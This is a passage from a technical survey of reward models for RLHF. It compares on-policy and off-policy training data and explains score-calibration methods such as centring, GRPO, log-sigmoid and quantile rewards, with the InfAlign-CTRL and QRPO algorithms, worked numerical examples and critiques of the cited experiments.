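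LeVine and colleagues then tried to detect the shifts from the raw scores alone, treating a pair as suspicious when both of its scores were low. Given one pair with translated summaries and one unaltered pair, this test would pick out the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated prompts the figure was 63%. The test would miss a response that the reward model overrates, because that response has a high score.

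### Training on another model's responses

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing only which model wrote the training responses. They wanted to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, to answer medical questions. For each of 5,000 prompts, they collected a pair of responses, either from Qwen3-8B-Base itself (on-policy) or from Gemini 2.5 Pro (off-policy). GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained one reward model on its choices between on-policy responses and another on its choices between off-policy responses, then used each to train Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning.

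GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, to give a win rate. The policies' answers to health questions from the HealthBench test were also graded against expert-written criteria.

| Writer of the reward model's training responses | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (on-policy) | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
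| Gemini 2.5 Pro (off-policy) | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both, with twice as many pairs | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Training on the stronger model's responses produced a worse reward model by both measures, although even that reward model more than doubled the policy's win rate. With about 1,000 test prompts, the 4.4-point gap between the on-policy and off-policy win rates is a little more than twice its standard error. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be larger, and the researchers report only one result for each reward model.

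Combining the Gemini and on-policy pairs raised the win rate by 3.9 points over on-policy data alone but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an LLM judge. That is plausible, since GPT-4.1 both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. But the combined reward model was also trained on twice as many of GPT-4.1's preferences, so the higher win rate may come from the amount of data rather than its source. A test with 10,000 on-policy pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

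Gemini's responses were more useful for revising rubrics than for training a reward model. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and used the weighted share of criteria that a response met as its reward. Rubrics based on the prompt alone gave a win rate of 21.7% and a HealthBench score of 0.3004. When GPT-4.1 revised each rubric using one pair of Gemini responses, these rose to 26.5% and 0.3163. The Bradley-Terry reward model, also trained on one Gemini pair per prompt, did worse on both measures. A rubric rewards only what its criteria mention, which probably kept Gemini's habits that had nothing to do with quality from affecting the reward.

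The rubrics were still less accurate on a stronger model's responses. On 1,000 prompts, the prompt-only rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice for 66.2% of pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base but only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Unfamiliar writing may not explain all of this drop. Good answers are often close in quality and may meet all the same criteria, and ties counted as errors.

Off-policy data may also work better in large amounts. Zhang and colleagues note that others have trained successful Bradley-Terry reward models on up to 20 million off-policy examples. A dataset that large, with responses from many writers, is more likely to include some that resemble the new model's. The disadvantage of off-policy data in their experiment may therefore apply mainly to specialised fields, where large datasets are hard to find.

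*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) also reports an advantage for on-policy training. Its scorer was a language model trained to reason about several responses before comparing them, and the comparisons served as rewards. Judges trained on-policy gave better results than judges trained off-policy and judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

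### Accurate judges that train worse policies

A judge that is highly accurate on one writer's responses may not be useful for training another writer. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a large judge, which they call Gold, to predict which of two human-written Reddit stories had more votes. They then used Gold to label more pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller judges on those labels. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

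On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size tested. The researchers then used the judges to train language models. At each step, a policy wrote two stories, a judge picked one, and the update made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked. Gold compared the resulting policies, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins. But the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

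In one comparison, the judges and the policy all had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460 while still training on that judge's preferences. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the reasoning judge had reached 542, even though that judge had agreed with Gold on only 60.0% of human-written pairs and the trained one had agreed on 83.2%.

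This looks like over-optimisation against a judge on responses unlike those it was trained on. The training prompts for the judges and the policies came from the same broad source, so the main shift was from human-written to model-written stories. The two types of judge are harder to compare because they differ in training method as well as in whether they reason.

Gold is another weak point. It matched the Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but nobody measured its agreement with people on the policies' stories. Gold is also a verdict-only judge, from the same model family as the smaller ones and trained in the same way. The smaller judges may share Gold's errors on model-written stories, which would raise their policies' ratings without improving the stories. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The late fall from 803 to 501 is firmer evidence than the comparison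 between judge types because it compares one policy with itself, but it also relies on Gold's verdicts.

### Strong in best-of-N, weak in reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the same reward models in best-of-N and in reinforcement learning. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy started as Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on their nine test tasks.

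Three of the 17 reward models were deliberately made bad, for example by reversing the preference labels. The other 14 fall into three groups that differ in their starting language model and preference data. The preference data came from two collections, Tulu and Skywork.

| Reward models | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with Tulu data or both collections | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
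| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Tulu data or both collections | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 built on a Tulu model, with Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 14 on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but the worst in PPO, where they barely improved the policy. The Skywork-only reward models also lagged in PPO despite good benchmark scores, but they were unremarkable in best-of-16. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark accuracy made little difference in PPO. The policy trained with the least accurate one scored 60.2, and the policy trained with the most accurate one scored 59.8.

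Malik and colleagues use "off-policy" differently from Zhang and colleagues. When they call the Llama-based reward models off-policy, they are referring to the model each reward model started from, not to the source of its training responses. One Llama-based and one Tulu-based reward model were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The Llama-based one scored 5 points higher on the benchmark, but its policy scored about 6 points lower. Because both reward models were trained on the same responses, the source of those responses can't explain the gap.

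Part of it may be that the policy changed during training. In best-of-16, every response came from the starting policy, whereas PPO's responses became increasingly unlike that policy's. The Llama-based reward models may have been accurate on the starting policy's responses and less accurate on the later ones, though Malik and colleagues didn't measure their accuracy during training. Reward models also slightly favour text from related models, which could have pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

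Another possible cause is the spread of the scores, which affects PPO but not best-of-N. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the KL penalty reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This makes a difference in spread a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out, since two reward models' spreads can differ by a much larger factor than those two penalties do.

The results for the Skywork-only reward models don't separate the effect of prompts from the effect of responses either. Malik and colleagues attribute these models' weaker PPO results to a mismatch in prompts, because the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection. But that collection also includes responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that PPO was training, so leaving out the Tulu data removed both the familiar prompts and the on-policy responses.

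Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model on a model from the same lineage as the policy. Zhang and colleagues instead built their reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used them to train a policy from the unrelated Qwen family. With on-policy data, the win rate still rose from 10.8% to 26.8%. Their policy had received much less training beforehand, so it had more room to improve, and even a seriously flawed reward model might have helped it. Neither experiment varied both the reward model's lineage and which model wrote its training responses, so they don't show which matters more.

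## Restating a score relative to reference samples

Reference-based calibration restates a response's score without retraining the reward model. For a response y to a prompt x, a developer samples K responses z₁, …, z_K to the same prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the same reward model, and compares r(x, y) with their scores. Methods differ in how they make this comparison, but all of them remove the arbitrary offset, because a constant added to every score for a prompt shifts the response and the reference samples equally. None of them reverses the reward model's order within a prompt, so a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first stays first or, at best, ties for first.

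### Subtracting the mean

The centred score subtracts the mean score of the reference responses:

c(x, y) = r(x, y) − m(x), where m(x) = (r(x, z₁) + … + r(x, z_K)) / K.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the score relative to reference samples as the reward in reinforcement learning and call it a contrastive reward. Their reference policy is the supervised fine-tuned model that training starts from. They sample and score its responses once, before reinforcement learning begins.

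Since each score gap is a log-odds of preference, the centred score is the average log-odds that a person prefers y to a reference sample. A centred score of zero means that y scores as well as the average reference response to that prompt. The quality this represents can vary between prompts, because the reference policy may answer some prompts better than others.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that centring does not change the exact solution of KL-regularised training, because it shifts every score for a given prompt by the same constant. In practice, it can still make training updates less noisy.

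Shen and colleagues also argue that centring reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. A simple case shows what centring does and doesn't contribute. Suppose scores are 0 or 1, and the reward model gives a bad response a 1 with probability a and a good response a 0 with probability b. A policy whose responses are good with probability p then has an average score of a + (1 − a − b) · p. Subtracting the same expression for the reference policy leaves

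(1 − a − b) · (p − p_ref).

Centring cancels the constant a but leaves the factor 1 − a − b, which was already in the raw average and shrinks the result as the reward model makes more errors. The cancellation requires the reward model to have the same error rates on both policies' responses, which may stop being true once the policy writes differently from the reference policy.

Shen and colleagues give a different formula, with an extra factor that they interpret as giving difficult prompts less weight. This formula can't be right in general. If the reward model is perfect, 90% of the reference policy's responses are good, and the policy in training is still identical to the reference policy, then the average centred score must be zero, but their formula gives 0.144.

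The method reintroduces the offset when it returns centred scores to the original scale. It multiplies them by the running average of the raw scores divided by the running average of the centred scores. If those averages are 2 and 0.5, the multiplier is 4. Adding 10 to every raw score changes none of the reward model's predicted preferences, but it raises the multiplier to 24. Because the KL penalty stays the same size, an arbitrary constant affects how far the policy moves. The multiplier is also unstable early in training, when the policy still resembles the reference policy and the average centred score is close to zero.

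### Dividing by the spread

Centring leaves differences in spread untouched. The standardised score corrects these too, by dividing the centred score by the standard deviation s(x) of the reference scores:

(r(x, y) − m(x)) / s(x).

Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same positive number no longer has any effect. In the earlier filtering example, one prompt's four scores were the other's multiplied by four. If these scores came from reference samples, both sets would become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and responses to the prompt with the wider spread would no longer fill both places in the filtered pool.

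Standardising scores is an improvement only if the difference in spread between prompts was an artefact. For example, the reference policy may write four nearly identical answers to one prompt, and two excellent and two useless answers to another. Standardising makes the small differences on the first prompt look as large as the real ones on the second.

### GRPO compares with the current policy

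*DeepSeekMath* introduced the best-known method that standardises scores within a prompt, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step, GRPO samples a group of G responses to a prompt from a recent copy of the policy in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses the group's average reward as the baseline, in place of the separate network that PPO trains to estimate one. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the full formula for a response's advantage, the number that determines whether an update makes the response more or less likely:

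Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

The group-relative advantage has the same form as the standardised score, but the comparison group changes as the policy does. Suppose a response scores 1.4, and the group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.93. Its advantage is 0.97, so the update makes it more likely. If training later raises the group's mean to 1.8 with the same spread, the same response has an advantage of −0.43, and the update makes it less likely. Its standardised score against a fixed reference policy with the first group's mean and standard deviation would stay at 0.97.

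Advantages in a GRPO group always average zero, so they can't show whether the policy has improved since training began. The average centred score against a fixed reference policy can show this, at least as measured by the reward model. Fixed samples also take less compute, because a developer can generate them before training and reuse them. Their drawback is that a much-improved policy may outscore nearly all of them, whereas GRPO always compares responses with others at the policy's current level.

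GRPO compares each response's score with the mean score of a group that includes that response. In a group of four, this makes the score's distance from the mean a quarter smaller than its distance from the average of the other three. A method called RLOO uses that leave-one-out average instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the two distances differ only by the factor G / (G − 1), where G is the group size. With separate reference samples, the response's own score isn't part of the average it is compared with.

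Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Suppose each response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't:

| Share of group correct | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 9.95 | −0.10 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | No signal | No signal |

For a prompt with success rate p, the division multiplies the prompt's weight in training by 1 / √(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so very hard and very easy prompts gain the most weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the factor as the slope of 2 · arcsin(√p). With large groups, GRPO therefore in effect maximises the average of that function over prompts instead of the average success rate.

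*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the extra weight as a bias and removes the division, along with a separate division by response length. The resulting algorithm, Dr. GRPO, uses only centred scores. *Reinforcement Learning* adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable. Standardised scores computed from fixed reference samples would have the same problem on prompts whose reference scores hardly differ.

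### Passing the gap through a log-sigmoid

Centred and standardised scores have no upper limit, so a policy can always gain by pushing a response that is already good to a still higher score. Wang and colleagues' method makes such gains shrink. It compares the raw score with a reference value r_ref(x), which represents a good response to that prompt, and uses

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

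The formula follows from defining a good response as one that a person would prefer to a response scoring r_ref(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, response y is good with probability σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)). Suppose the trained policy should be the reference policy with each response reweighted by this probability raised to the power 1/β. The exact solution of KL-regularised training reweights each response by exp(reward / β), so the two match when the reward is the logarithm of the probability, log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

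Raising the raw score from 4 below the reference value to 2 below it increases the transformed score u from −4.02 to −2.13, a gain of 1.89. Raising it from 2 above to 4 above increases u from −0.13 to −0.02, a gain of 0.11. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that would beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, compared with 1.01 for training on transformed scores. They doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the smaller adjustment seems safer.

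The effect of the transformation depends on the reference value. If it is too low, nearly every response falls in the flat region, where a higher score adds little reward. If it is too high, the transformation is close to a straight line and has almost no effect. Using zero for every prompt would be arbitrary because the scores have an arbitrary offset. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues use an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

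The transformation also changes the result when developers add scores from several reward models. Suppose one response would beat the reference responses with probability 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and another with probability 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.99 for harmlessness. Their raw log-odds both sum to 4.39, because the second response's greater harmlessness offsets its lower helpfulness. Adding the log-sigmoid scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the first response ranks higher. The product is the probability that a response is good in both respects, provided that the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response.

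Unlike the standardised score, the log-sigmoid score doesn't correct a distorted spread. If overfitting has made all the gaps on a prompt four times too wide, σ turns them into overconfident probabilities.

### The quantile score

The quantile score uses only the order of the reward-model scores, counting each win over a reference response as 1 and each tie as ½. Its exact value, q(x, y), is the average over all responses the reference policy might write, and the average over K samples estimates it. Balashankar and colleagues prove that q(x, y) has the following properties.

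The restated score preserves the order of responses within a prompt. If y scores at least as high as y′, then y outscores every reference response that y′ outscores, and it outscores or ties with every one that y′ ties with. Each comparison therefore counts at least as much for y as for y′, so the average is at least as high for y. Two responses with different original scores get the same restated score when no reference response scores between them or ties with either.

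Any strictly increasing transformation of the raw scores leaves the quantile score unchanged. If g is such a transformation, g(r(x, y)) is greater than g(r(x, z)) exactly when r(x, y) is greater than r(x, z), and ties remain ties, so every comparison has the same result. The transformation can differ from prompt to prompt. It can add an arbitrary offset, stretch the scale or distort it unevenly, for example by squeezing all the high scores together. Raw, centred, standardised and log-sigmoid scores therefore all give the same quantile score.

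The quantile scores of the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed on [0, 1], provided that no two responses tie. For any u between 0 and 1, let t be the raw score that a share u of these responses do not exceed. A response has a quantile score of at most u exactly when its raw score is at most t, and the probability of this for a random reference response is u. A quantile score of 0.9 therefore marks the top tenth of the reference policy's responses on every prompt.

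Quantile scores of reference responses are not uniformly distributed when rewards can tie. If a reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is correct 90% of the time, correct answers have a quantile score of 0.55 and wrong ones 0.05. The average over reference responses is still exactly 0.5, because a tie counts as half for both responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) counts ties in full, which would give correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0.1, for an average of 0.91. The two conventions agree when there are no ties, but they can differ greatly for an LLM judge that uses only a few grades.

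Uniformity also solves a computational problem. In the exact solution of KL-regularised training, Z(x) is the average of exp(reward / β) over the reference policy's responses. Matrenok and colleagues estimate that, with β = 0.1 and raw scores that follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate of Z(x) would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because extremely rare responses with very high scores dominate the average. With quantile scores, the average is a simple integral:

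Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u / β) du = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

The normalizing constant is the same for every prompt and can be computed without samples. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,203, so the optimal policy makes a response with a quantile score of 1 about ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy (e¹⁰ / 2,203). No response can gain more than that, however high its raw score. Training still needs reference samples to estimate the quantile scores.

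Balashankar and colleagues add a second transformation, which they choose based on how developers will use the trained policy. For a policy that will run with best-of-4, they use e^(10q), which weights differences near the top of the range far more than those near the bottom. They use a different function when an attacker might sample many responses and pick the worst. When there are no ties, quantile scores have the same distribution for every reward model and prompt, so the researchers could compare these functions in a simple simulation before training any language model.

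### A worked example with two prompts

Suppose a developer has one new response to each of two prompts and room for only one of them in a training set. The developer has scored ten reference responses to each prompt:

- Prompt A: −1.0, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1
- Prompt B: 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference mean | 0.50 | 4.50 |
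| Reference standard deviation | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| New response, raw score | 1.40 | 4.65 |
| Centred score | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Standardised score | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Log-sigmoid score | −0.72 | −0.79 |
| Quantile score | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The reference value for the log-sigmoid scores is the 85th percentile, estimated as the mean plus 1.04 standard deviations. This gives 1.46 for A and 4.84 for B. The raw scores favour the response to B by more than three points, but all four corrected scores favour the response to A.

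The developer can't tell from these numbers which is right. Perhaps A is a hard mathematics problem that the reference policy always gets wrong, B is a simple factual question that it always answers correctly, and the new response to A is a well-written wrong answer. The response to B is then the better training example, and centring has removed the information that would have shown this. Or perhaps the reference policy answers both prompts about equally well, but the reward model gives every response to B four extra points because of its topic. The response to A is then the better choice. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs something besides reward scores, such as human ratings of a few responses to each prompt.

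The quantile scores are also further from 0.5 than the preference probabilities the reward model predicts. On prompt A, the new response outscores eight of the ten reference responses, for a quantile score of 0.8, but some of the gaps are small. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each gap and averaging the results gives a 68% chance that a person would prefer the new response to a random reference response. On prompt B, the quantile score is 0.6 and the predicted chance is 54%. The scores differ because a quantile score counts a win by 0.05 the same as a win by 5. This reduces the effect of gaps that overfitting has exaggerated, but it loses information when the gaps are accurate.

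The centred score is also more sensitive to an extreme reference score than the quantile score is. If A's highest reference response scored 12.1 instead of 2.1, the reference mean would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and the new response's centred score would fall from 0.9 to −0.1. Its quantile score would stay at 0.8. One overrated reference sample can therefore distort every centred score for a prompt, but with ten samples it can shift a quantile score by at most 0.1.

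### How many reference samples

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the quantile score. Balashankar and colleagues use a standard statistical bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

largest error over all responses to the prompt ≤ √(log(2/δ) / (2K)).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.136 for the K = 100 samples per prompt that they use, and 0.43 for K = 10. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 738 samples per prompt.

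The bound covers every possible response at once, so the error for one particular response is usually smaller. Its standard error is √(q(1 − q) / K), where q is the exact quantile score, and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors:

| K | Bound for all responses | 95% margin at q = 0.5 | 95% margin at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
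| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

(The margins for K = 10 are approximate, since the estimate can only move in steps of 0.1.)

In the worked example, the quantile scores of 0.8 and 0.6 differ by 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.2, so ten samples can't establish that the response to A has the higher quantile score. The centred scores differ by 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.33, which is stronger evidence that the response to A has the higher centred score. Centring on the mean can need fewer samples when no score is extreme, because it uses the sizes of the gaps between the response's score and the reference scores as well as their signs.

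Sampling error mainly affects comparisons across prompts. An error in the reference mean shifts the centred scores of all the responses to a prompt equally, so it can't change their order. Errors in the quantile estimates can't reverse the order either, but too few samples can create ties. With K = 1, the quantile score is the result of a single comparison. With K = 10, a response that truly outscores 95% of reference responses has a 60% chance of beating all ten samples. If it does, it gets a score of 1, the same as a response that outscores 99.9%.

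Such ties are especially likely when a stronger model writes the new responses. Matrenok and colleagues, who use 1 to 20 reference samples per prompt, point out that these responses fall in the sparse upper tail of the reference scores, where a few more samples don't necessarily make the estimates more precise. Most of the new responses already have quantile estimates close to 1, and distinguishing 0.99 from 0.999 would take roughly a thousand samples. Centred scores still separate these responses, but this is useful only if the reward model ranks them correctly.

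Drawing 100 samples for each of 10,000 prompts means generating and scoring a million responses. Shen and colleagues compare one, three and five samples for each prompt. Wang and colleagues use 64 samples for each prompt to train two small predictors, one for the mean of a prompt's reference scores and one for their standard deviation. They assume the scores are normally distributed, so they can estimate any percentile from the prompt alone. The 75th percentile, for example, is roughly the predicted mean plus 0.7 predicted standard deviations. This avoids sampling for each new prompt, but adds the predictors' errors and any error from assuming a normal distribution.

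### Scores plotted against ranks

Balashankar and colleagues base their claim that reward models are miscalibrated on the plot of scores against ranks described earlier. For most prompts, the points were far from the diagonal, where uniformly distributed scores would fall.

A perfect reward model could fail this test. Suppose the true quality of the reference policy's responses follows a normal distribution and the reward model's scores match it exactly. Among 100 responses, the scores would typically run from about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean to 2.5 above it. If the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a response one standard deviation above the mean would score 0.70, but its rank would be 0.84. The points would form an S-shaped curve because middling responses are more common than very good or very bad ones. The scorer described earlier that ranks responses by length alone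 could pass, even though it is useless as a reward model.

The plot shows that the same gap in raw scores can span many ranks on one prompt and few on another, so converting scores to quantiles would make a real difference to training or filtering. It can't show whether either would improve. In the worked example, the reference scores for both prompts are spread fairly evenly, so both would lie close to the diagonal after rescaling, but the raw and corrected scores still disagree about which new response is better.

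## Training on reference-calibrated rewards

Training one policy on quantile scores and another on raw scores tests more directly whether quantile scores help. Two algorithms from 2025 use the quantile score as a training target. InfAlign-CTRL, which Balashankar and colleagues presented at ICML, feeds it into ordinary reinforcement learning. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, fits the policy to it by regression and doesn't have to sample from the policy during training.

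### A reward whose average is a win rate

Since a policy's average quantile score is its win rate over the reference policy, as judged by the reward model, using quantile scores as the reward turns the KL-regularised objective into

(win rate over π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Training on reference-calibrated rewards brings the training target closer to the win rates that developers usually report. It also rewards a given gain in rank equally on every prompt, unlike training on raw scores.

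When no two responses tie, the exact solution has the same win rate and the same KL divergence on every prompt, and both depend only on β:

| β | Win rate over the reference policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 3.61 |

Best-of-N does almost as well. Best-of-9 also wins 90% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.31. Using the logarithm of the quantile score q as the reward reproduces best-of-N exactly when N = 1/β + 1, because this reward reweights responses by exp(log q / β) = q^(1/β) and best-of-N reweights them by qᴺ⁻¹.

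### Choosing a reward for best-of-4

These win rates compare single responses. Balashankar and colleagues argue that if a developer plans to run the trained policy with best-of-4, training should instead target the rate at which the best of four responses from the trained policy beats the best of four from the reference policy. They prove that for any inference-time procedure of this kind, there is some reward whose KL-regularised solution is optimal. The proof starts from the optimal policy, so it doesn't help anyone find the reward. Computing the reward in general would require evaluating the policy on every possible response.

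InfAlign-CTRL considers only rewards that are functions of the quantile score. It has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, sample K = 100 responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Convert the raw score of each new response into a quantile score u, then apply a function Φ(u) suited to how the policy will run.
3. Use the result as the reward in PPO, with the usual KL penalty.

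Their function for best-of-4, e^(10u), does nearly as well in simulation as the best one they could derive. Their formulas show its effect. The table compares this function with the plain quantile score, with β adjusted so that both policies have a KL divergence of 1.30.

| | Reward u | Reward e^(10u) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, single responses | 90% | 84% |
| Win rate, best-of-4 | 91% | 95% |
| Share of responses in the reference policy's top 1% | 10% | 22% |
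| Share in its worse half | 0.7% | 13% |

The second policy writes many more poor responses, but best-of-4 almost always discards them, since the chance that all four responses fall in the worse half is about 0.03%. The policy also writes excellent responses more than twice as often. A developer who trained this way and then served single responses would lose six points of win rate.

Balashankar and colleagues use the term worst-of-N for the case where an attacker picks the most harmful of N responses. When N is 4, they use the reward −e^(−10u), which rises steeply among the worst responses and is almost flat among the better ones, so training concentrates on avoiding the worst.

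### What the theorem guarantees

Balashankar and colleagues prove that the win rate and KL divergence of the exact solution don't depend on the reward model or the reference policy. The result covers single responses, best-of-N, worst-of-N and any other procedure that reweights responses by a function of their quantile score.

The proof uses only each response's quantile score, u. For the reference policy's responses, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for the trained policy's responses, it has a density proportional to e^(Φ(u)/β). Neither distribution depends on the text of the responses or their raw scores, so the win rate and the divergence don't either.

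The theorem assumes that no two responses to a prompt tie and that each one is very unlikely. It also assumes exact quantile scores and a policy that reaches the exact solution, while real training uses 100 samples and an optimiser that stops short of that solution. The assumption that matters most for response quality is that the same reward model is used for both the training scores and the win rate. Training with the earlier scorer, which ranks responses by length alone, would produce the same 90% win rate at β = 0.1 when measured by that scorer, even if longer answers were no better.

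### InfAlign-CTRL's results

Balashankar and colleagues therefore used a different judge in their experiments. The reward models and the policy started from PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and the judge was a reward model built on the larger PaLM-2 M. They trained on two sets of dialogues from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.09 and compared win rates at equal KL divergence. This is fairer than comparing at equal β, because rescaling a reward changes how far the policy moves.

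With no transformation and single responses, InfAlign-CTRL achieved better win rates for a given KL divergence than the other methods on both dialogue tasks, and matched the best of them on summarisation. The other methods were PPO on raw scores and three algorithms that also aim at win rate: IPO, BOND and BonBon. With the exponential transformations, the gains over the best competing method were:

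| Task | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 win rate | Up to 3% |
| Summarisation | Best-of-4 win rate | Up to 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 win rate | Up to 5% |

These are the largest gaps along each curve, so typical gains were smaller. Balashankar and colleagues say the harmlessness run used calibration "based on the median rewards per-prompt". That sounds like centring rather than a quantile score, so it is unclear which correction produced the 5%.

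As the formulas predicted, e^(5u) did better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, and both beat the competing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32. Exponential functions also did better when the policy kept sampling until a response passed the reference policy's 85th percentile, with at most 32 attempts. The theorem's formulas for best-of-N don't describe this procedure, so the result is some evidence that the method tolerates a mismatch between the function and the sampling procedure.

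The judge agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task, which is similar to how often people agree with each other. But it was trained on the same preference datasets as the smaller reward models. If those datasets favor long or confident-sounding responses, the judge and the reward models may have learned the same bias, and the judge would then score a policy higher for exploiting it.

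The researchers estimate that sampling and scoring the reference responses took about 29% of total training time. The share is this low because they trained for the equivalent of 80 epochs, or passes through the prompts. They assume a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each prompt takes 100 units of compute for calibration and 240 for training. With 8 epochs, calibration would take 81% of the total by the same arithmetic.

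### The comparison with GRPO

InfAlign-CTRL performed about as well as GRPO on single responses and better with best-of-4, but the comparison used a restricted version of GRPO. Balashankar and colleagues sampled GRPO's groups of responses from the fixed starting policy instead of the current one, ran only one round of its outer loop, and trained for two epochs with 100 samples per prompt so that both methods scored the same number of responses.

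The best-of-4 advantage is also unsurprising, since only InfAlign-CTRL used a reward designed for best-of-4. The single-response result is more informative because, with groups from a fixed policy, it nearly compares standardised scores with quantile scores. The two did about equally well, which suggests that any correction for each prompt's offset and spread may capture much of the benefit. This is only suggestive, since the algorithms also differ in other ways.

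InfAlign-CTRL scores the reference samples before training, but PPO still has to generate responses from the current policy at every step. InfAlign-CTRL needs less sampling during training than GRPO because it doesn't require a large group of responses for each prompt.

### How QRPO turns a quantile into a target

QRPO avoids sampling during training altogether. Taking logarithms of the exact solution and rearranging gives

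β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x).

The left side measures how much more or less likely a response is under the best policy than under the reference policy. If Z(x) were known, a developer could train the policy by least squares, using the right side as the target for every scored response, regardless of its source.

Estimating Z(x) from raw scores is impractical when β is 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues show that, for normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the number of samples needed grows as e^((s/β)²). For s = 1, this factor falls from e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.1 (about 10⁴³, though they round it to 10⁴⁰) to about 55 at β = 0.5. The difficulty therefore comes from the small values of β that developers prefer.

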